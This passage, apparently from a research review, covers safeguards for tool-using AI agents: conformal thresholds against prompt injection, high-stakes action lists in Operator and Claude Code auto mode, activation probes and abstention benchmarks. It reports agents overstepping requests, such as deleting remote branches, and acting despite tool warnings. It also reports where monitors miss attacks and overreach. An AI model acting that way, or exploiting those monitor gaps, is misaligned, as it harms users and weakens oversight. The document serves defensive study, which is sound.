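The experiments used recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks came from InjecAgent and from AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tools. Rahman and colleagues randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets, usually 20 times, and worked out what each safeguard would have allowed. They did not rerun the agents, so the results don't show whether a blocked agent would have found another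 way to finish its task.

On InjecAgent, the safeguard with one overall budget let through every attacked target field, while thresholds set by role let none through. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 10% budget for whole actions allowed violations in 10.5% of target fields, and thresholds set by role again allowed none.

Another AgentDojo test set a common 1% budget for target fields. Role thresholds kept average violations between 0.0% and 0.3% across the six models. Four versions of a single threshold, including some that gave dangerous or rare fields more weight, each exceeded the budget on at least one model, and the worst allowed 21.2%. Weighting the loss therefore did not replace separate thresholds. This test used an artificially good score, computed using the attacker's text. With the score described above, which a real safeguard could compute, the worst model's average was also no more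 than 0.3%, under a 2% budget. Even when no violations were recorded, the true rate could have been as high as 2.1% on the single test splits with a reported interval.

The main comparison, averaged over the six models, shows what this protection cost.

| Safeguard | Attacks that changed a high-risk field | Tasks completed if flagged calls are blocked | Tasks completed if flagged fields are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
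|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0.0% |
| One threshold for whole actions | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| One threshold per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| Fixed limit on each argument, no guarantee | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |

Separate thresholds and tighter budgets both contributed to the drop from 27.4% to 9.9% of tasks. The whole-action safeguard had a 10% budget, while the role thresholds had to meet budgets of 1% or 2%. Restoring trusted values recovers much of the loss where such values exist.

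The last row comes from a simplified imitation of PACT, a system that traces where each argument's value came from. This safeguard stopped nearly all attacks and interfered with far fewer harmless fields. But when the authors kept the thresholds fixed and changed the model or the type of attack, it met a 2% target budget in an average of 61% of conditions, compared with 100% for role thresholds.

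Most of that robustness comes from the roles, because fixed limits for each role, chosen without the conformal rule, also met the budget in all of these conditions. The rule helped more after recalibration on data from the new conditions, meeting the budget in 97.5% of them, compared with 89.4% for the fixed limits.

The guarantee looks stronger on the benchmarks than it would be in ordinary use, because the budget is a share of all target fields, attacked or not, and attackers had targeted between 85% and 94% of those fields in the benchmarks. If attackers reach only one target field in 200, every attack can succeed and the failure rate will still be 0.5%, within a 1% budget. The roles were meant to prevent this kind of dilution, but it can still happen within a single role. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, which bounds the share of attacks that succeed,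 however rare attacks are. The developer then needs enough examples of attacks, and future attacks have to resemble them.

### New tools and unfamiliar attacks

The safeguard was calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four tool suites and tested on the fourth, whose tools and argument names were all different. Role thresholds stayed within a 2% budget in all 24 combinations of model and suite, and whole-action thresholds did so in 12 of them. Roles transfer well because a recipient in Slack and an account at a bank are both targets. However, the guarantee does not cover the new suite, because that suite's fields are not exchangeable with the calibration fields. The safeguard also blocked or changed about 42% of harmless fields.

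It did worse on attacks that did not leave the attacker's exact value in the text the agent read, because the score detects copied text and so lost much of its signal. A single threshold fixed on the old attacks exceeded the budget. Role thresholds recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attacks stayed within the budget, but did so by interfering with most harmless fields (77% to 84% with two of the scores a real safeguard could compute). Recalibration also requires someone to collect and label the new attacks first.

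### Fields and whole actions

A budget on fields limits only wrong values. An agent can fill in every field correctly and still choose the wrong tool, make calls in the wrong order or omit an action. For example, it may delete a file that it should have archived, pay an invoice before the approval arrives, or fail to send a warning because an attacker persuaded it not to. Private information can also leak through a field that counts as low-risk, such as the body of an email to a legitimate recipient. Rahman and colleagues list all four failures as outside their guarantee.

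CORA partly does this, because its Guardian judges the whole proposed step. But Feng and colleagues set one budget and one threshold for all steps, so nothing separately limits failures among payments or permission grants. Their results show why a single threshold is appealing. On the tasks they wrote to contain dangers, CORA responded correctly in 79.8% of cases, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM, an agent without the safeguard. CORA's rate of needless interventions was 19.2% on those tasks and 0.4% on harmless ones. But its harm rate on the dangerous tasks was slightly higher than AutoGLM's, at 4.37% against 3.58%. The conformal guarantee does not cover this test, because Feng and colleagues wrote the tasks separately from the calibration data.

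A developer could combine the two designs by sorting whole steps into regions, such as payments to new recipients, permission grants and messages, and calibrating CORA's threshold separately in each. But a rare region may have too few calibration cases. If 1% of the 1,075 calibration cases in Feng and colleagues' test were payments to new recipients, there would be about 11 of them, and the lowest risk budget that could be guaranteed for that region would be 1/12, or 8.3%. To keep the test's 5% budget, the developer would have to label at least eight more such payments or pool them with another kind of step.

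## How do designers specify which situations are high-stakes?

The calibration rule can be applied to any region that a developer fixes beforehand, even a useless one such as "actions on Tuesdays". Picking the regions that matter takes judgement about harm, and designers mostly rely on four criteria: how severe the harm from a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, and how much authority the agent would exercise, for instance by using an administrator's password. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) draws on a safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51, that defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm. A list of high-stakes regions uses only severity, and the risk score covers probability.

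### One command at two times of day

Suppose an agent that manages an online shop's servers proposes to restart one of them. The command is the same whether the agent proposes it at 3 a.m., during a scheduled maintenance window when twelve people are browsing the shop, or at noon on a sale day, when 40,000 are.

The two cases differ in severity, but someone has to work out the consequences to see this. At night a few people have to reload a page, while at noon the shop loses orders and the other servers may fail under the extra load. These consequences can't be determined from the command alone, so the developer has to define severity in terms of conditions the safeguard can observe, such as the current load and the number of healthy servers.

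Irreversibility is a misleading criterion if the developer applies it to the command. A restart counts as reversible because the server is back within two minutes whether or not orders are lost, but the lost orders may never be recovered. The criterion works if the developer applies it to the consequences, but this requires the same information as judging severity.

The number of people affected is the easiest to measure, because software can count open connections. But the count can be low when the stakes are high. A single connection at 3 a.m. might belong to a warehouse system halfway through writing the day's stock figures.

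Authority here can mean technical privilege or permission. A restart requires the same privilege during the maintenance window as at noon, so a rule about administrator commands flags both restarts or neither. The company has approved restarts during the window but not at noon, and a safeguard with access to the maintenance calendar could check for that permission.

The developer might therefore define the high-stakes region as any restart that happens outside an approved window, with more than 1,000 open connections, or with no other healthy server. The last condition matters because maintenance can itself raise the stakes. If engineers have taken the backup server offline, restarting the remaining one takes the shop offline even at 3 a.m., and a region defined only by time of day would not include that restart.

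### Confirmation, supervision and refusal

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an agent that uses a web browser. OpenAI separated the user's goals, called tasks, from the steps towards them, called actions, and sorted both by how severe the possible harm is and how easily it can be reversed. For example, buying shoes is a task. Searching for shoes and opening the checkout page are actions that need no special care, but completing the purchase needs a safeguard.

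Operator has three safeguards of this kind. It asks for confirmation before finalising actions that change something in the world. On certain websites, it uses a "watch mode" that pauses whenever the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. It also refuses some tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the same three safeguards for a later agent, which also had a research tool and a command terminal, and gives more detail about some categories.

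| Response | Operator, January 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for confirmation | Purchases, emails, deletion of calendar events | Purchases and emails; "critical" actions include permission changes, high-stakes communications and financial transactions |
| Require supervision | Certain websites, such as email services | The rest of a browser session after it enters a sensitive context, such as a logged-in email or bank account |
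| Refuse | Banking transactions, share trading, high-stakes decisions | Account transfers, gambling, trade in regulated goods, decisions on housing, employment or credit that use highly sensitive personal data |

Supervision applies to a whole website, so reading a newsletter in a mailbox is treated the same as sending a letter of resignation. But a website is easy to recognise, and a rule that stays on for the rest of the session can also cover harm that develops over several steps. Confirmation applies only at particular moments, so it interrupts the user less, but the agent has to recognise those moments. Some categories also give little guidance. To apply "high-stakes communications", for example, someone must already know which messages are high-stakes.

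OpenAI also tested Operator without these safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use and found 13 errors. Users could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, a wrong food order, two bulk removals of email labels, and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

The email and the food order match actions that OpenAI names as needing confirmation. The reminder is harder to classify because most reminders are harmless. This one is high-stakes because of its subject, so a list of action types would need an added rule about content to identify it. With only one such case in 100 prompts, the true rate could be anywhere from far below 0.1% to about 5%.

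### Labels and a judge

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, start from irreversibility alone. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft in which several agents browse the web, write code and handle files while a user follows along. The developer gives every type of action one of three labels:

- *Always irreversible*, such as uploading a file. The user has to approve the action.
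- *Never irreversible*, such as scrolling. The action runs at once.
- *Maybe irreversible*, such as clicking a button. A judge decides whether the user has to approve it.

The judge is a language model that receives the proposed action and the history that led to it. Its instructions require the user's approval for any action that could affect the user's safety or security, or cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo. They also require approval for any action that affects data integrity, privacy or important system state, or that could affect other people or outside organisations in any impactful way. The instructions give examples, such as submitting a form, which requires approval, and moving the focus on a page, which doesn't. When the judge is unsure, it is instructed to ask the user.

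The labels save effort because no model has to evaluate a scroll. However, they only describe interface operations, and the stakes of a click depend on which button is clicked. A click on "Restart" would go to the judge, which could distinguish a restart at noon from one at night only if the history included the load or the calendar.

The judge also answers only yes or no. A form with a spelling mistake and a wiped database can both get a yes, so they would share a region and a risk budget. A developer who wants a tighter budget for the database has to have the judge rate severity as well, or divide the cases that get a yes by type of action.

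Such an answer can still define a region, as long as the developer fixes both the model and its instructions before calibration. If they switch to a newer model, some cases will move into or out of the region, and the old threshold will no longer be calibrated for it. They can fix this by running the new model on the stored cases and recalibrating.

### The block rules of a coding agent

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a more detailed list. Claude Code is a programming agent that can run commands on a developer's computer, and auto mode replaces most of its requests for permission with automatic checks. Reading and searching files need no check. Edits inside the project folder skip it too, because the developer can review them in version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier,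 a language model that compares them with more than twenty block rules in four groups:

- Destroying data or sending it outside, for example by deleting cloud storage in bulk.
- Weakening security, for example by disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions.
- Crossing a trust boundary, for example by running code from an outside source or searching for passwords that happen to work.
- Bypassing review or affecting other people, for example by releasing software to customers or changing a shared job that the agent did not create.

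Authority matters more here than in the other specifications, because the rules both protect passwords and permission settings and depend on what the user has approved. In one incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in the code. The agent started deleting branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

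Anthropic's current documentation divides the rules into hard ones, which the user's intent cannot override, and soft ones, which a sufficiently specific instruction can override. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Whether an action falls in a blocked region therefore depends partly on the user's words, which are difficult to interpret. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged the user's consent.

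The documentation also contains a crude test for important machines. Unless an organisation lists its own sensitive hosts, the rules treat any host with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive, and opening a remote shell on it requires explicit approval. The name is a proxy for whether anyone depends on the machine, which the safeguard cannot detect. If the shop's server is called prod-web-3, the agent needs approval at any hour, but servers named after planets are not covered until somebody lists them.

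Designers also revise their lists. The original post listed pushing code directly to the main branch as a blocked action. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode now allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use, except branches whose names suggest a release or deployment, which the classifier judges case by case. It still blocks pushes that overwrite history or expose secrets.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two changes that give the classifier more context. Before a push, the classifier now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine in one place and a leak in another. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it receives the current state of the repository, which indicates what the command would erase. Better wording alone could not have enabled the classifier to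 distinguish these cases, because it lacked this information.

The same post contains a severity scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Anthropic used the scale to grade sessions after they ended. A developer could use similar examples to set budgets, perhaps 0.1% for actions at 7 or above and 1% for the rest. But a model would have to score each action before it happened, without knowing the outcome. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

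### Deriving regions from a hazard analysis

Designers can find candidate high-stakes situations in incident logs, but only after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong. Safety engineers have methods for finding dangers earlier, although Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of these methods in frontier AI as comparatively limited. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as its designer intended. This suits AI agents, since an agent can give a server a harmful command even when both are working correctly.

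The method has four steps. For the agent that looks after the shop's servers, they might go as follows.

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses to prevent are customers' orders and the company's data. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under bad conditions. One hazard is that the shop is unavailable while customers are using it. Another is that a server stops while it holds orders it has not yet saved.
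2. **Model who controls what.** An engineer gives the agent its tasks and keeps the maintenance calendar. The agent sends restart commands to a deployment program, which stops and starts the servers. Load figures and health checks flow back to the agent.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks in what circumstances it would create a hazard. STPA prescribes four ways of asking, which the table below applies to a restart.
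4. **Explain how each unsafe action could come about.** The agent might restart a server at peak load because the calendar still shows a window that the engineer has postponed, or because its load figures are ten minutes old. It might also take a shared server for a test machine. Anthropic describes this last mistake in its post on auto mode as a misunderstanding of the "blast radius", meaning how far an action's effects reach.

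| How a restart can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | A server hangs at noon and the agent leaves it hanging |
| The agent gives the command | No other healthy server is running |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent restarts the second server before the first is back |
| The command stops too soon or continues too long | A restart of all servers ends halfway and leaves two incompatible versions running |

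The second and third rows are easy to turn into regions, such as "restart while no other healthy server is running". The fourth step shows what the safeguard has to observe. For example, if the calendar can be out of date, the safeguard also needs a recent load figure. STPA does not involve estimating how probable each failure is, so a rare but disastrous one stays on the list.

The first row doesn't fit the guarantees, because they count every deferral as a loss of zero. So an agent that waits for approval while the server hangs has not failed, even if the shop loses orders the whole time. Penalizing harmful delays would invalidate the proof, because the loss could then rise as the agent became more cautious. The developer needs another protection against delay, such as a standby engineer or a restart procedure the company has approved in advance.

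For a general-purpose agent, the first step transfers best, since most users want to avoid losing the same few things: money, data, privacy, health and access to their accounts. The third step is much harder because "restart server 2" has a limited set of effects, while "click" or "run this script" can do almost anything. An analyst can instead specify effects, such as paying, deleting, publishing and granting access, but the safeguard then has to infer the effect from the command. Anthropic's classifier attempts this and is instructed to judge what a script would do, even if the agent wrote it earlier under a harmless name.

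The analysis also depends on what the analysts know. If they overlook a possible loss in the first step, they will not look in the later steps for ways it could happen.

### Operational design domains

Designers of automated vehicles specify where the system may operate, rather than which situations are high-stakes. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, includes geography, time of day, weather and road features among these conditions.

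The first version of UN Regulation No. 157, for example, allowed automated lane keeping at up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. When the car is about to leave these conditions, it signals the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car slows to a stop.

The server agent could also have an ODD that limits it to restarting twelve named servers during an approved window, when there are fewer than 1,000 open connections, another server is healthy, and the load figures are less than a minute old. Software can check all of these conditions. The ODD would also help with calibration if the developer collects the calibration cases under the same conditions, because leaving the domain would then be a sign that those cases no longer represent what the agent faces. The cases may also stop being representative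 inside the domain, since traffic and attacks can change there too.

A developer who defines an ODD still needs a list of high-stakes regions, with separate budgets for the dangerous cases inside the domain. A lorry can brake suddenly in front of a car that is well within its domain, and a restart that satisfies all the conditions above can interrupt a server before it has saved an order.

General-purpose agents lack a comparable set of dimensions. Road engineers can describe most trips by speed, weather, road type and traffic, but nobody has agreed on how to describe everything a person might do on the web. Users also change an agent's operating conditions whenever they connect a new account or install a tool. Designers can still define something similar to an ODD for parts of an agent's work. Auto mode, for instance, initially treats only the working folder and the remote copies configured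 for that project as trusted, and an organisation can add its own servers and storage.

Ordinary vehicles also have a familiar way to stop, but an agent that halts while moving a database may leave the database in a worse state than if the agent had finished or never started.

### A legal list and the power to amend it

Annex III of the European Union's AI Act (2024) lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas:

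- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
- access to essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area, the annex names particular uses, such as filtering job applications, assessing a person's creditworthiness and dispatching emergency services. Providers of these systems must manage risks and provide for human oversight, among other duties. Article 6 exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A listed system that profiles people is never exempt.

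The law classifies a system by its intended purpose, whereas a conditional guarantee needs a rule that classifies each decision. The annex includes a tool for screening job applicants whether the tool is about to reject a thousand people or sort their files by date, and it excludes the shop's server agent at any time of day. The annex is therefore most useful as a source of candidate high-stakes regions. A developer could use its entry on recruitment to define a region of actions that reject an applicant, and its entry on credit to define a region of actions that refuse a loan. The ChatGPT agent's refusal category for employment and credit decisions partly overlaps with these entries.

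Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to add or modify uses on the Act's list of high-risk uses through a delegated act, without new legislation. The use must fall within one of the list's eight areas, and its risk must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission must consider, among other things, how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect, how autonomously the system acts and how easily someone could correct the outcome. These are close to the criteria product designers use. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk.

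The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can stop such a change by objecting. The Act also requires the Commission to review once a year whether amendments are needed. But Article 7 does not allow the Commission to add a ninth area, so covering a danger outside the existing eight requires ordinary legislation.

### What protecting a few tasks would cost

Defining high-stakes regions narrowly makes expensive safeguards affordable. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, answers a common objection to such safeguards, which is that any company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. He argues that the objection assumes the company pays for every action. If an ordinary action costs 1, and a share f of actions costs c instead, the average cost is

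(1 − f) · 1 + f · c = 1 + f(c − 1).

With f = 0.1% and c = 100, the increase is 9.9%. The extra money could pay for more checks by other models or for a separate agent that its developer has examined more thoroughly.

Gooen suggests two ways to confine the safety tax. Developers can learn to recognise critical tasks, such as moving a major corporate database. They can also design work so that dangerous steps pass through a few places, as companies do when they give only a few employees direct access to the bank account. In the comments on *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a reader asked what the "top n%" of tasks was a percentage of, and the reply gave a production database as an example but no general measure. Calculating the safety tax requires a general measure, because the total depends heavily on how many actions qualify.

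Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls by Anthropic's customers' agents appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This figure is rough, since Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. Other kinds of work may have a different share. The table shows how much safeguards would add to the total cost at this share and at two others.

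| Actions that get the safeguard | Added cost if it is 10 times as expensive | Added cost if it is 100 times as expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Gooen's example) | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 0.8% (apparently irreversible calls) | 7.2% | 79.2% |
| 1.1% (Gooen's example plus 1% false alarms) | 9.9% | 108.9% |

Designers can therefore afford a 100-fold cost for only a small part of the irreversible actions, so they also have to rank those actions by severity. False alarms matter even more. If a detector catches the critical 0.1% of actions but also flags 1% of ordinary ones, most of the extra money goes on the ordinary actions, and the total cost more than doubles.

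Gooen himself raises the most serious objection, that risk may be spread across so many tasks that nobody can isolate the dangerous ones. He doesn't expect this, given decent efforts to prevent it, but he offers no data. Suppose a safeguard prevents 95% of the harm in the tasks it covers. If those tasks account for 90% of all expected harm, the safeguard cuts total expected harm by 85.5%. If they account for 30%, it cuts the total by 28.5%, however much the developer spends on each task.

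The 0.8% figure is inconclusive because it measures a share of actions rather than of harm. Anthropic also had to judge each call in isolation and could not reconstruct longer sequences. A hundred harmless-looking database queries may together reveal a customer list, and a series of small edits may leave a program open to attack, even if no single step is irreversible.

Some spread-out risks still pass through a point where a safeguard can catch them. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project folder, but it examines the contents of a push before the code leaves the machine. Similarly, the customer list may have to pass through an outgoing message. Other harms have no such point because they happen when a person acts on what the agent has produced. After Operator set the medication reminder for the wrong date, the user could be harmed by following it, without any further action from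 Operator.

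## Can high-stakes situations be recognised from the input?

Ordinary software can identify some high-stakes regions exactly, such as payments to new recipients. Other regions, such as OpenAI's "high-stakes communications", depend on meaning, so the safeguard needs a detector, which is a rule or model that classifies a case as inside or outside the region based on the input. The detector's recall is the share of high-stakes cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of low-stakes cases it flags. Most detectors give each case a score, so a developer can catch more high-stakes cases by lowering the cutoff, but this also flags more low-stakes cases.

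A conditional guarantee can hold for the cases a detector flags, even if the detector is poor, as long as the developer freezes the detector before calibration. How much protection this gives depends on how many of the dangerous cases the detector flags.

### Probing a model's activations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that needs very little compute. A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that takes these activations as input. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, which uses 8,192 numbers per token. They took the activations from layer 31, which they chose by cross-validation.

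The simplest probe multiplies each of the 8,192 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results, which gives one score per token. It then averages these scores over the text. The attention probe, which did best in development, learns two sets of weights, q and v. For a text with token activations a₁ to a_S, its output is

σ(w₁ · (v·a₁) + … + w_S · (v·a_S)).

Here v·aₛ measures how strongly token s suggests high stakes, and wₛ, which is proportional to exp(q·aₛ), determines how much that token counts. σ converts the weighted total into a number between 0 and 1. In one request about a signal jammer, the word "jammer" had a high score for stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes.

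A probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many. This comparison assumes that the probed model is already doing the user's task, so its activations require no extra computation.

For training data, McKenzie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, with the same topic and kind of user. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is dumping waste into the sea, and another class loses interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message to fit each situation, keeping the two as similar as it could. The messages varied in language, length, tone and style. After the researchers removed unclear cases and samples dominated by telltale words such as "trivial", about 8,000 training examples remained.

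They tested the probes on six other collections of text, which GPT-4o also labelled.

| Test set | Content | Test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, including harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 |
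| Mental Health | Statements from social media | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

For comparison, language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters classified the same texts, either from a prompt alone or after further training. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best of these models caught 55%.

This can be low even though the probe's average AUROC is 0.916, because the AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including those that flag a third of harmless cases. An AUROC of 0.916 means that a random high-stakes case scores higher than a random low-stakes case about 92% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most monitors could work alone if false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending the flagged cases to a check that uses more compute.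 The filter would have a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, which lets the probe catch far more high-stakes cases.

When a trained 8-billion-parameter monitor judged only the 40% of cases about which the probe was least certain, the two together did as well as the monitor did alone on all cases. Adding 32 labelled cases from the test domains also improved the probes, and with more such cases the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor.

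Hand-written examples showed how the attention probe could fail. It flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It could also underrate the stakes of prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering", and it gave a request for instructions on harassing people a lower score when the request followed one for a holiday itinerary.

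### What the test sets leave out

GPT-4o rated the stakes of each text from 1 to 10, and McKenzie and colleagues discarded every text that scored from 4 to 7 or whose rating was uncertain. The 43% recall therefore applies only to cases that were clear by GPT-4o's ratings. If a third of the high-stakes cases in an agent's work were ambiguous and the probe caught 20% of those, its overall recall would be about 35%. The false-positive rate would probably also be worse, because low-stakes cases that score 5 are harder to distinguish from high-stakes ones than those that score 1.

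They also balanced each test set so that half of its cases were high-stakes. This hides how many alarms would be false in practice, although it doesn't change recall or the false-positive rate. With 43% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, 98% of the flagged cases in a balanced set are truly high-stakes. If high-stakes cases make up 1% of an agent's work, that share falls to 30%, and if they make up 0.1%, it falls to 4%.

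The balance also matters for combining detectors. McKenzie and colleagues sent the monitor the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. In a balanced set, the median lies near the boundary between the two classes. If 99% of cases are harmless, the median case is an ordinary harmless one, and the monitor would mostly receive cases like it. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment.

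Setting the cutoff for a 1% false-positive rate is also difficult, because it requires many labelled low-stakes cases from the setting where the system will be used. The smallest test set had only 43 such cases, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 2.3%. The labels are less of a concern, since human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other, although agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming. On the Mental Health set, the probes did worse than almost all the monitors, and the researchers could not identify why.

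The main gap for agents is that only one of the six datasets, ToolACE, involves tools. The other five test whether a text is about something serious, not whether the agent's next action is high-stakes. In a conversation about a heart condition, the riskiest action may be a calendar search, while a harmless-looking session on a web shop's server may end with a midday restart that takes the shop offline.

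### Misses and false alarms in auto mode

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which applies the block rules described earlier, works in two stages. The first stage quickly decides whether to block an action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage receives the same material and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on real tool calls by its employees, real actions in which the agent had overreached, and synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

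| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses among 52 overreaching actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. A developer who cared only about catching dangerous actions would use the first stage alone, which blocks one in twelve ordinary calls.

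The 17% miss rate represents about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%. The 17% may also be too low, because Anthropic found the actions in sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore contains no dangerous actions that everybody overlooked.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined were the misjudgements of consent described earlier. It tried to prevent them by rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

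Giving the classifier more input did not help either. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results, because explanations could persuade it to approve something and results could contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier performed worse on the overreaching actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

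Better-chosen context later helped the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including the repository checks described earlier. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

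### How well people recognise danger

An agent that defers usually hands the decision to its user, so the user's ability to recognise danger also matters. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

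The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

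The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a real owner. But real users seem to behave similarly. They approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, although they reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them, or they may disagree with plans more often.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

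The guarantees don't cover such mistakes, because a deferral counts as a loss of zero. If users caught only 13.6% of the 90 harmful payments that the agent deferred in the earlier example, about 78 would still go through, even though the agent kept to its budget.

Users may judge requests better when they get fewer of them and the cases really are dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode whenever a session touches production infrastructure and then checks each call by hand. The engineer has in effect defined a high-stakes region and recognises it himself, but the article doesn't report how many mistakes he catches.

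### Agents that know the risk and act anyway

A developer might not need a separate detector if the agent could tell when not to act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AGENTABSTAIN* with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to act. For example, the user may ask for a briefing based on an approved 2024 document. In one version the records agree, but in the other the registry gives the year as 2025.

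The agent passes a pair only if it acts in the first version and refuses or asks for clarification in the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of cases where they should act and 59.1% of cases where they should not.

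One of the eight categories covers high-stakes actions that the agent could recognise from the request or the tool descriptions before acting. The best model passed 53.3% of these pairs and the worst 6.7%. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs and each model attempted each pair once, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

The models also refused at about the same rate whether the task was to change something (63.0%) or only to report information (62.0%). They seem to have taken little account of whether a mistake would lead to a wrong report or a wrong transfer.

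In many of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed. In three of the categories, warnings appear only during the task. In 74% of the failures to abstain in these categories, a tool had returned the warning before the agent went ahead. In another task, seven models cancelled a flight and only then pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

Liu and colleagues tested models available by May 2026, and later ones may do better. But models that got better at completing tasks did not reliably get better at abstaining. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining, while successive models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting but worse at abstaining.

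An earlier experiment separates knowing about a risk from recognising it in practice. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 records of agents doing something risky in simulated tools, and made three tests from each:

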